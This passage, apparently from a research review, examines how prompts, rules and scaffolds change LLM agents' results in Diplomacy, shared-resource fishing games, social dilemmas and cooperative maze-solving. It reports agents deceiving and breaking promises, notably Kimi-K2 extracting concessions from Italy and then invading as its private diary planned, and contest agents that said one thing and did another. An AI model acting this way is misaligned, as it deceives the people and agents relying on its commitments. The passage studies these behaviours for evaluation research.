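A more detailed description can also contain more errors. The paper's sample entry for Venice lists Tyrolia among the nearest supply centres, but Tyrolia is not a supply centre under the standard rules. If that line appeared in a real game, a model might send an army there and gain nothing, and an observer would probably blame the model's strategy.

When a model takes more than 30 seconds or returns an unusable order, the program prompts it again. If that fails, the program orders the unit to hold. With this setup, 24-billion-parameter models can finish a match for about a dollar, without fine-tuning. Finishing is weak evidence of skill, because a model that returned only unusable orders would also reach the end. The validity of the orders and the results of the games are better evidence.

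### Which changes made orders succeed

Full games use many tokens, and their results vary too much for quick comparisons. Duffy and colleagues therefore froze a game at one phase and replayed it 30 to 120 times with different prompts, a method they call Critical State Analysis. It uses about one-eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games to 1930.

They chose the 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small to play all seven powers because it made many errors. Three changes significantly raised the share of orders that succeeded, and all three together worked best:

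- adding a short list of possible moves after the detailed description, which already contained them
- explaining support orders and giving 12 examples
- leaving past orders out of the prompt for writing new ones

The first change added no information and the third removed some, so the model's difficulty was partly in using the information it already had. Past orders can reveal an opponent's plans, but the researchers had noticed that they also influenced the new orders models wrote. The explanation of support orders mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support itself.

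These results show that the observation format, the way a scaffold describes the environment to an agent, is part of elicitation. The model's results improved even though the model and the rules stayed the same. But order success is an imperfect measure of how well the model reads the description, because a legal move can fail when another unit blocks it. With one model playing every power, a prompt could also raise order success by making the seven players collide less often.

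Invalid orders are a more direct sign of trouble. In the main benchmark, which used simpler prompts, the game engine rejected 6 to 14% of orders, depending on the model. Most models gave more invalid orders per turn as they gained units, but the number hardly changed for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. A weaker model can therefore play well early on but lose control of a large army because it can't keep track of the board.

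### Prompts against passivity

Even with a readable board, many models left more than half of their units holding, which rarely wins territory. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. The table shows how often Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, issued hold orders.

| Prompt | Main addition | Hold orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Brief instructions | 58.9 |
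| V1 | Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8 |
| V2 | Most holds waste a turn, and even failed moves tie down enemies | 40.8 |
| V3 | Holding never wins; name the centres you will capture | 24.1 |

For all the models tested, moves succeeded more often with each version, and Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18% with V3. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the baseline prompts and 9 of 10 with V3, and it captured nearly twice as many supply centres. If the prompts made no difference, a gap in wins that large would appear about 2% of the time.

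V3 contains advice about how to play, and it adds examples of support orders that help with the notation. Its claim about holding is false as a general rule, because a unit sometimes has to hold to protect a supply centre. Fulcrum's note to its poetry agents, by contrast, told them something true about the task. A prompt that demands conquest can't show how aggressive a model is by default. V3 may also work best against passive opponents, and small models with the baseline prompts tend to be passive.

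### How the rankings changed

For the benchmark itself, Duffy and colleagues used the baseline prompts, to avoid steering the models. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. The game score is

score = last year survived + supply centres held + years left on the clock after a win

The published scores are consistent with adding the number of years survived since 1900 to the number of centres held, so a player that survives to the final year, 1925, with 16 centres scores 41. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, while Mistral-Small scored 31.1. A player that survived with a single centre would score 26, so most of each total reflects survival.

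The baseline prompts already tell players to expand aggressively and avoid holding, and Duffy and colleagues describe them as the product of months of optimisation across different families of models. The difference between baseline and V3 therefore leaves out any gains the team made between the first, barely playable version and the baseline.

Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, an August 2025 article by Duffy, compares baseline and aggressive prompts for newer models, again over 20 games as France. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the baseline prompts, but o3 led overall. GPT-5 went from an easy victim with the baseline prompt to a strong contender with the aggressive one, a change that an evaluator who tried only one prompt would have missed.

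Removing negotiation also widened the margin at the top, where o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages and by 0.65 in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suspect that when players could talk, good relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. Having less to read in games without messages probably doesn't explain o3's larger lead, since o3 was among the models least affected by a crowded board. The 0.65-point lead could easily have been chance, so the change in the margin may be partly luck.

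### How much thinking the description does

The detailed description may include analysis that the player would otherwise have to do. It lists nearby enemies, which a weak player might overlook as threats, and possible supports, which show how units can be combined. Duffy and colleagues call this format essential for coordinated manoeuvres, particularly for models that struggled with spatial reasoning. A good score with it is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out the geography for itself.

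The best reply is that human players get the geography from the map, and the model still chooses its own orders and allies. Under Zhang and colleagues' standard, a scaffold should leave to the model every decision the test is meant to measure, so the answer depends on the test. Computed routes are fair help in a test of negotiation but not in a test of spatial reasoning. The support lists are a harder case because spotting that two units can combine is part of tactics. An evaluator could remove only those lists and see how far the score falls.

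In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can work out the result of a turn when they have the board in text. They gave models a position and all seven players' orders, then asked for the next position, which the rules fully determine. GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole board correctly 40.5% of the time overall, but only 10.1% of the time in movement phases, when units move and fight. Assuming that every order succeeds gives a correct board 51.1% of the time overall and 4.8% of the time in movement phases.

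GPT-6-Sol did much better unit by unit, scoring 96.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly placed units. But small error rates add up, so a model that is right about each of 30 units 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only 40% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 65.1% overall and 30.8% in movement phases after fine-tuning on game records. GPT-6-Sol's result could also change with a different description of the board.

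When GPT-6-Sol saw only one player's orders, it correctly predicted the whole next board 7.5% of the time, about as often as a rule that carries out those orders and leaves the other players' units in place. Asking it to predict the other players' behaviour as well raised its accuracy to 11.9%.

Ni and colleagues also used a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to choose among up to ten candidate sets of orders. Given the opponents' moves, it chose nearly as well as the rules engine allowed. Without that information, more candidates barely helped. A clearer description of the board, or even a rules engine for testing moves, would therefore still leave the player with the hard problem of predicting its opponents' moves.

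### Prompts tuned on particular models

A prompt tuned on one model can also favour that model in a comparison. Duffy and colleagues tested their three changes on Devstral-Small, and they illustrate the aggressive prompts mainly with Mistral-Small, which comes from the same company. V3 did improve move success in every model they tested, and they ranked models on the baseline prompts. But GPT-5's jump shows that baseline prompts can also favour models that need little guidance.

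Tuning a prompt separately for each model is fairer, though it may help only some of them. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, did this for models answering forecasting questions. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 with a control prompt and 21.5 with the best optimised one, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.3 with the control and at most 18.1 with the optimised prompts. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the results are only suggestive.

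A fair comparison would give every model the same tuning budget, test on positions that weren't used for tuning, and report the baseline and tuned scores together. This is affordable for small models, because 120 replays of frozen positions cost less than $10.

### Reading errors that look like strategy

In a game record, a model's failure to read the board can look like a decision. For example, the scaffold replaces an unusable order with a hold. If the published hold rates include those replacements, some of the apparent passivity comes from unusable orders.

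Broken promises are harder to interpret. Duffy and colleagues followed four models through eight games each, using GPT-4o to find promises in the models' messages and check whether their next orders matched. The models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom.

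The same pattern could come from the difficulty of writing the orders. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving a neighbour alone, but keeping a promise of support requires naming the right unit and the exact move. GPT-4o was instructed to count a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise. The baseline prompt listed the supports available for a player's own units but instructed the model to work out supports for other powers' units itself. It therefore gave the least help with the orders needed to keep a promise of support.

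After each round of talks, the model wrote a summary for its own later use, having been warned that it would not see the full negotiations when it chose its orders. If the summary left out a promise, the model could break it by accident.

Some betrayals were clearly deliberate. Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded concessions from Italy and got them all. It then invaded, after writing in its private diary that moving on Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings.

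The summaries could help separate the two explanations, because the model must state which agreed moves it intends to carry out. If it intended to keep a promise but its order failed, it probably misread the board or wrote the order incorrectly, whereas a model that planned to break the promise did so deliberately. Evaluators could also add supports for allies' units to the list of possible orders and see whether models break fewer promises.

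A similar test would help explain why the agents in Welfare Diplomacy trusted players who exploited them. Their prompt showed where every unit could go, but the model had to notice for itself which of its centres were in danger. In their written reasoning, the agents kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began, which suggests that they saw the threat but misjudged it. If an explicit list of threatened centres led them to defend themselves, that would be evidence that they had overlooked the threat instead.

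## Negotiation and shared-resource games: prompts, rules and agent designs that change cooperation

In Diplomacy, an agent that misreads the board can appear to break a promise. Shared-resource games have simpler rules, so it is easier to tell whether agents have misunderstood the situation or are knowingly acting selfishly. Researchers have also changed more of the set-up in these games, including the prompts, rules and agent designs.

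### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing ends.

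The safe limit is the most the group can catch without leaving a smaller stock for the next month. For a stock of h tons, it is the largest x for which

2(h − x) ≥ h

so the group can safely take half the fish. With a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

Suppose each agent takes 12 tons instead. The group removes 60, the remaining 40 double to 80, and the safe limit falls to 8 per agent. If they all take 12 again, 20 tons remain and double to 40. In the third month there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 12, so the agents empty the lake and finish with 32 tons each. If they all took 10 every month, each would finish the year with 120.

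Survival time is the number of months before the collapse, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Piatti and colleagues ran models from 2023 and 2024 five times in each of three versions of the game. The other two versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Most models never lasted all 12 months, and several used up the resource in the first month.

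To find out why, the researchers tested the models on separate skills, with 150 problems per skill. A model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This suggests that the failures came partly from poor reasoning. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation can't show which skill mattered.

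Talking also helped the agents conserve the resource, and overuse rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations from the game. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch in at most 30% of the problems they faced alone.

### A hint that contains the answer

Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. The program calculated the amount from the current stock. The added sentence lengthened survival by four months on average.

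*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with several of the original models and some newer ones. It also tested a game with the same mathematical structure but a different story, in which housemates must clear away trash before it makes the house unlivable. The table shows the average number of months, out of 12, that groups survived. Each average comes from only a few runs.

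| Model | Fishing | Fishing with the hint | Clearing trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 did not need the hint. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the hint, but caught the ideal 120 tons per agent with it. Llama-2-13B emptied the lake with or without the hint, so a model needs some ability to use it.

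The hint combines a moral question with a number, and GPT-4o's results suggest that the number accounted for much of the hint's effect. Without the hint, its agents survived the year but caught only 71 tons each, compared with 116 with the hint. If the hint had only made them less greedy, they would have caught less. An evaluator could check this by giving some agents only the number and others only the question.

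By the standard Zhang and colleagues proposed for agent benchmarks, the hint is fair when testing whether agents respect a limit they know, but it gives away the answer when testing whether they can work out the limit themselves.

### The story and the order of play

Eight of the models that failed at fishing also played the trash game, and five of them survived every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as an explanation. They also noticed that agents discussed taking turns in the trash game but never in the fishing game.

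A simpler explanation may be that the obvious goal in the trash game is to clean up, which protects the house, while the obvious goal in the fishing game is to catch a lot of fish, which destroys the stock. A model could therefore pass the trash game without thinking ahead, in which case the higher scores would be weak evidence that it understands the arithmetic.

The order of play also lowers some scores. Agents make their first catch before they can talk, so a group that empties the lake in the first month never gets to negotiate. Curvo and colleagues tested mixed groups, which show what a weak model can do when the lake survives long enough for the agents to talk. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it caught too much at first but cut back after the others proposed a limit, and the group lasted 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in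 three lasted the year, and with three, the stock collapsed in the first month.

GPT-4o-mini could therefore keep to a limit that someone else proposed. Its one-month score in a group of its own copies shows that the copies overfished at the start, but not whether they could have agreed on a limit. Letting the agents talk before the first catch would be an easy way to test this.

How long the group survived depended on which model the partners used as well as how many partners there were. When four GPT-4-turbo agents replaced the DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group lasted only 3.7 months on average, although groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents survived the full year.

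### Newer models in a harder version

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a version of the fishing game in which each agent needs 7 units per round, from its catch or its savings. An agent that falls short drops out for good. The five agents together need 35 units per round and can safely take 50 when the lake is full. The main score, intact survival, is the share of runs that last 12 rounds without anyone starving.

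Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, averaged 52.5%. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 failed in all of theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished and its lake always lasted 12 rounds, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived to the end.

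Haiku and Mistral Large 3 both scored zero, but Haiku needed to catch less, while Mistral Large 3 needed to catch more or share better. A prompt that only urged restraint might have helped Haiku and hurt Mistral Large 3. The eight models include small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano, so their average is a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do.

### Changing the rules of the game

A hint changes the agents and leaves the game as it was. *CoopEval*, a benchmark that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the agents' instructions fixed and changes the game. It uses four social dilemmas, in which selfish play leads to a worse result for everyone than cooperation would:

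- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each has a reason to undercut the other.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. The second player always earns more by keeping them.
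- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players can give up 1 point to provide half a point to everyone, including themselves.

The researchers tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in every pairing or trio. They told each model to maximise its own points. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

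| Rules | What changes | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | Nothing; players meet once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of playing again | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short record | Players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent games | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, long record | Players also see the recent games of the partner's past partners | 0.227 | – |
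| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Defecting is the best way to follow the instruction in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the score of 0.072 does not indicate a lack of ability.

A contract can change that. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 because the two transfers cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

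Repetition encourages cooperation because a player who defects now risks losing the other player's cooperation later. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns the player an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points, while defecting from the start earns an average of 3 + (4 × 1) = 7.

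Tewolde and colleagues prove that, if future rounds are likely enough, repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with long records can all sustain cooperation between rational, selfish players. Universal defection is also stable under all four, so theory doesn't predict which result the agents will reach. In mediation and contracts, the agents themselves proposed the mediator's plan or the payments and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

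With mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.243, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.760 and 0.868. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action in its written reasoning, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The longer reputation records lowered the average score, although the margins of error overlap. Theory predicts that the extra information will help players punish the right people. The models may have had trouble using it, as they did with past orders in Diplomacy.

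The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more points become more common. Cooperation rises to nearly 1 because the weaker models disappear, not because any individual model gets better at the game.

A cooperative prompt affects only the agents whose operators choose to use it. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a community of four GPT-4o agents in Piatti and colleagues' study, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. New rules apply to every player, but someone has to enforce them, and a contract is worthless if a player can refuse to pay. Tewolde and colleagues left testing agents with purpose-built scaffolds to future work, so their scores don't show how much a better agent design would add to better rules.

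### The same score from different changes

Rehm changed both the rules and the agents within one game. In one condition, agents could propose laws written as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group. With a full lake, lawmaking raised intact survival from 52.5% to 75.0%. The gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

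The average includes large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0% to 80%, while Mistral Small 4 fell from 60% to 20%. Writing and voting on laws also gives agents more chances to reason about the lake, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Giving agents the same computation budget with and without lawmaking would rule this out.

In the harshest version of the game, the lake shrinks until it holds 56 units of fish. The safe catch is then 28, enough for exactly four of the five agents. Lawmaking barely helped, raising intact survival from 0% to 2.5%.

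Switching on the models' extended reasoning also raised it, to 27.5%. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units, which agents could distribute by passing a law, raised it to the same level. The lake falls short by 7 units per round, so the reserve could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts.

The agents expelled members in all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, whereas all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs with a reserve. The scores match because the intact survival metric counts starvation as a failure but not expulsion, so the score alone doesn't show this difference.

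### A contest between agent designs

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, held as part of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which entrants could change only the scaffold. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with a limit on model calls per step. The 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

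Concordia is a framework for simulating social situations in text. A program called the game master describes what each agent observes. The agents reply in ordinary language with what they want to do, and the game master determines what happens. Designers assemble an agent from components. One might retrieve relevant memories, another might ask the model what the other characters want, and a third might compare possible actions. The scaffold combines their output into a prompt, which the model uses to choose an action.

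The entrants designed their agents quite differently. The winning agent, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the others while tracking its own expected profit. Another rated each action's potential loss from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest rating. A third, MegaMind, picked one of several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents.

Teams developed their agents on five kinds of public scenario: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, forming an alliance between villages, and playing games on a reality show. The organisers then scored the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with unfamiliar partners. In resident mode, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating alongside a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the team's agent was in the minority and had to adapt to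 the others' habits.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's worst possible score to its best. Smith and colleagues compared them with a baseline called the rational agent. Only five entries clearly beat it, and most did about as well or worse. On the Elo scale used in chess, the top entry scored 1588 and the baseline 1477. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead that size means winning about 65% of pairings.

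The leading entries then played against one another and the baseline. MegaMind, first in the earlier round, finished last with a score of 1433, behind the baseline's 1459. The winner had been fourth in the earlier round. Three other ranking methods give the same winner but put the baseline last, so it is clearer that MegaMind lost first place than that it finished last. A scaffold that works well with one set of partners may do poorly with another.

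Before the contest, the organisers labelled the skills that each scenario required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also lost track of their goals, and entrants reported that their agents often said one thing and did another.

In effect, the contest had many designers searching for better elicitation at once, a wider search than most research teams attempt. They found only modest gains over a simple baseline, so the small model itself may have been the main limit. Three features of the contest weaken that conclusion. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey, 14 said that too little computing power had held them back. Several participants scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final, a sign that they had tuned their agents too closely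 to the practice set. And teams that tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for the rest, so a longer search might have found better agents, although stronger teams may have been more inclined to experiment.

Running the same 25 scaffolds on a stronger model would help show whether the original model was the main limit. It probably was if scores rose sharply and the gaps between designs stayed small.

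### Revealing an ability or installing a disposition

A prompt that makes agents cooperate may reveal an ability they already had or give them a goal they would not otherwise have pursued. Evaluators need to know which happened, because the first concerns capability and the second concerns propensity.

The argument that prompted cooperation shows ability rests on the fact that a prompt doesn't change the trained model. If GPT-4o-mini agents keep a lake healthy for a year after reading one sentence, they were already able to do so when given that sentence. The result shows what an operator could get from the agents with suitable instructions. But it shows only that they can do the part of the task the prompt left to them, and in GovSim the program had already calculated the safe catch.

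The strongest evidence for an installed disposition comes from an experiment in which Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would permanently remove one named agent. Across 5,760 ballots, Rehm varied who the law would remove, how scarce the fish were and which short note, if any, ended the prompt. When fish were scarcest and the prompt had no note, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

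Some of the other notes only gave information, and these had little effect. They explained the shortage, pointed out that the rules allowed removal, or stated that the removed agent would leave unharmed. In GovSim, by contrast, a fact about the lake turned failure into success. The voters seem to have understood their situation already, and the notes about duty and self-interest changed what they were trying to achieve.

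The 91% figure therefore predicts how agents will vote only when an operator appeals to their sense of duty.

Rehm's conclusion that there is almost no stable disposition to discover may go too far, because the votes followed a pattern. When fish were plentiful and removing someone would have saved nobody, agents' votes on their own removal varied by at most 9 points across five conditions. The notes about duty and self-interest made a large difference only when a sacrifice could help. A model's disposition may be better described by how its behaviour varies with its instructions and circumstances than by a single rate. A propensity test would then report results for a range of prompts.

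Neutral wording does not remove the problem. Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation, but any wording is still one choice among many. Even the layout of a ballot can matter. In a second voting experiment, Rehm found that agents approved a removal 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 54.7% of the time when the law would remove someone only in a later round. The gap remained when agents saw the full program code, and they mentioned the removal in most of their written reasons for voting on the delayed version.

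A cleaner test of ability would use a prompt that supplies neither the answer nor a new goal. In GovSim, the prompt could ask agents to work out what will happen to the lake over the next few months before they choose a catch. If they then found the safe limit, the prompt would have revealed an ability to plan that they had not been using. If they succeeded only when the prompt stated the safe limit, they probably could not calculate it themselves. If they calculated it correctly but still exceeded it until someone appealed to fairness, the obstacle was their disposition.

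*CoopEval* offers another way to separate the two, by making cooperation the selfish choice. When a contract penalises defection, an agent told to maximise its own points has no selfish reason to defect. If it understands the contract and defects anyway, it lacks the ability to act in its own interest. GPT-4o's random choices are a failure of this kind.

Cooperation under such rules is much weaker evidence of a disposition to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, most of the reasons agents wrote for cooperating were based at least partly on their own payoff, and the same models nearly always defected under the original rules. These models may stop cooperating as soon as nobody enforces the contract.

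## Solving a problem by conversation: mazes split between agents and teams with one expert

In the shared-resource games, an agent could gain by taking more than its share. Agents that solve a puzzle together have less reason to hold back, so their score depends more on how well they reason and exchange information. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) studied that exchange using mazes that two agents had to solve by talking.

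### A maze in two halves

Each maze is a six-by-six grid of text symbols for walls, open cells, the start and the goal. Two agents each receive a copy of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show every cell. The agents take turns writing messages, up to 50 in all. They must agree on each move before making it, and the game ends if they step into a wall. They get no instructions on how to describe a cell or propose a move.

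Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions. In the first, a single agent had the full map. In the second, a single agent had both half maps and had to combine them. In the third, two copies of the model had one half each and had to talk to each other. The second condition is the solo baseline for the coordination gap, because the agent has the same information as the pair.

Since agents could describe their moves in any way, GPT-4.1 read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. A program then tried many coordinate systems and kept the reading most favourable to the agents. The main score is

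(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. They score below zero if they finish farther from the goal than they started. The researchers also report the share of mazes that agents solved completely, which is a much stricter measure.

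### How far the pairs fell

About half of the models solved nearly every maze with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when given the map as two halves, and almost all did worse when working in pairs. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies working together scored 0.39 and reached the goal in 1% of runs. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88 and reached the goal in 66%. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to have the largest drops in performance.

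GPT-5 was the main exception. Its pairs scored 0.99, and their few failures occurred because they wrote coordinates in a format the grading program did not recognise. They did almost as well on ten-by-ten mazes. Splitting the information therefore does not inevitably cause the gap.

Parts of the set-up may have widened the gap for other models. A lone agent could review its whole route before submitting it, whereas a pair could not take back a move once both agents had agreed on it. The prompts also told agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged them from describing their maps in full. The 50-message limit mattered little, because conversations usually ended within 20 to 40 messages.

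Grading caused some failures too. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the program counted as a failure. Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation, so the pairing partly explains the lower score. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded a sample, at least one of them disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 29% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Taking the majority vote of the three graders barely changed the average scores.

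### What the agents fail to establish

Two agents can misunderstand each other without noticing. In one conversation between copies of Grok-3, the first agent wrote coordinates as row then column, and the second as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither revealed the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first accepted this, although its own map showed an open path there. The first agent had also misreported a hidden cell as open, and the pair came to favour a move into a wall.

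Psychologists use the term "grounding" for making sure that both sides understand a message in the same way. o3 typically did this in its first message by stating that the top-left cell was (0,0), listing the contents of every cell, and asking about the hidden cells near the start. GPT-4.1-mini described only the cells next to the start and asked what its partner could see. Many small models never shared their maps.

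Davidson and colleagues used language models to label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. They scored grounding by whether and how early the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. The correlation between this score and success was 0.69. Agents that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the rest, but planning ahead brought no measurable benefit without grounding. The researchers controlled for model strength, but they caution that these are correlations, and stronger models tend to be better at both grounding and planning.

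### Who speaks first

Mixed pairs provide better evidence, because the same two models can take turns at opening the conversation.

| First speaker | Second speaker | Score | Mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1 |
| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Grok-3-mini | 0.42 | 18 |
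| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 0.76 | 48 |

Pairs did not perform as well as their stronger model, even though that model could veto any bad move. They usually did better when the stronger model spoke first. One reason is that models imitate their partners. When GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 agreed and proposed the next step. It did not list its map, though it would have done so if it had spoken first.

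The order did not always matter. o3 and GPT-4.1 scored the same in either order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did slightly worse when it sent the first message than when it replied, though the margins of error overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes short messages, which work with a copy of itself but give a weaker partner little information. The content of the first message therefore seems to matter more than the strength of the model that writes it.

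### Handing over after one message

To test the effect of the opening directly, Davidson and colleagues used a procedure they call relay inference. o3 starts a conversation with a weaker model. After K messages, the researchers replace o3 with a second copy of the weaker model, which receives o3's half map and the messages so far. The two weak agents then finish the maze. The researchers tried K = 2, 4, 6 and 8, with at least 100 runs for each. When K is 2, o3 has written only the opening message.

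Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents score 0.39 without help. GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.77 with o3 when o3 opens the conversation and stays to the end, so a handover, where o3 leaves after its first message, could be expected to add at most about 0.38. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weak models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that this closes much of the gap.

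In their 2025 preprint, Davidson and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which two weak agents start and o3 replaces one later. The longer the weak agents had talked, the less o3 could help, and they note that it struggled to recover after four messages. They suspect that o3 picks up the weak agents' style. A simpler reason may be that some pairs had already walked into a wall, which no later message can undo.

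o3's opening could not contain the solution, because o3 had seen only half of the maze. In that respect it differs from the hint in GovSim, which stated the safe catch. But a message that lists every cell in one half gives the other agent the complete maze, and that agent is then in much the same position as a lone agent with two half maps. The remedy may work because it transfers the map, because it fixes a coordinate system, or both.

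The handover also doesn't show what two GPT-4.1-mini agents could do without o3, because o3 chose what to share and how to write it, and those choices are part of the coordination that the test is meant to measure. Telling the agents to begin by listing every visible cell as (row, column) would be a simpler remedy, and would show whether the weak model can do this when told to. Davidson and colleagues did not try such an instruction, since they wanted to see how agents communicate without guidance. It might well help, because in the information-sharing game described earlier, Yadav and colleagues found that explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models held back by lack of competence.

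### Sending probabilities instead of text

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, changed what the agents send. They used similar mazes with only one correct route. Before each move, the agents exchanged four messages, and the last speaker chose the move. One wrong move ended the run.

In the simplest version, each message only proposes a move, which can hide useful information. Suppose each agent sees one of two digits, each 0 or 1, and action A is correct unless both digits are 0. All four combinations are about equally likely, but two zeros are slightly rarer than the rest. An agent that sees a 1 is certain that A is correct, and an agent that sees a 0 still slightly favours A. Each agent therefore recommends A whichever digit it sees, and its partner learns nothing from the recommendation. If the agent instead reports its probability that A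 is correct, the partner can infer a 1 from "100%" or a 0 from "just over 50%" and work out the right action.

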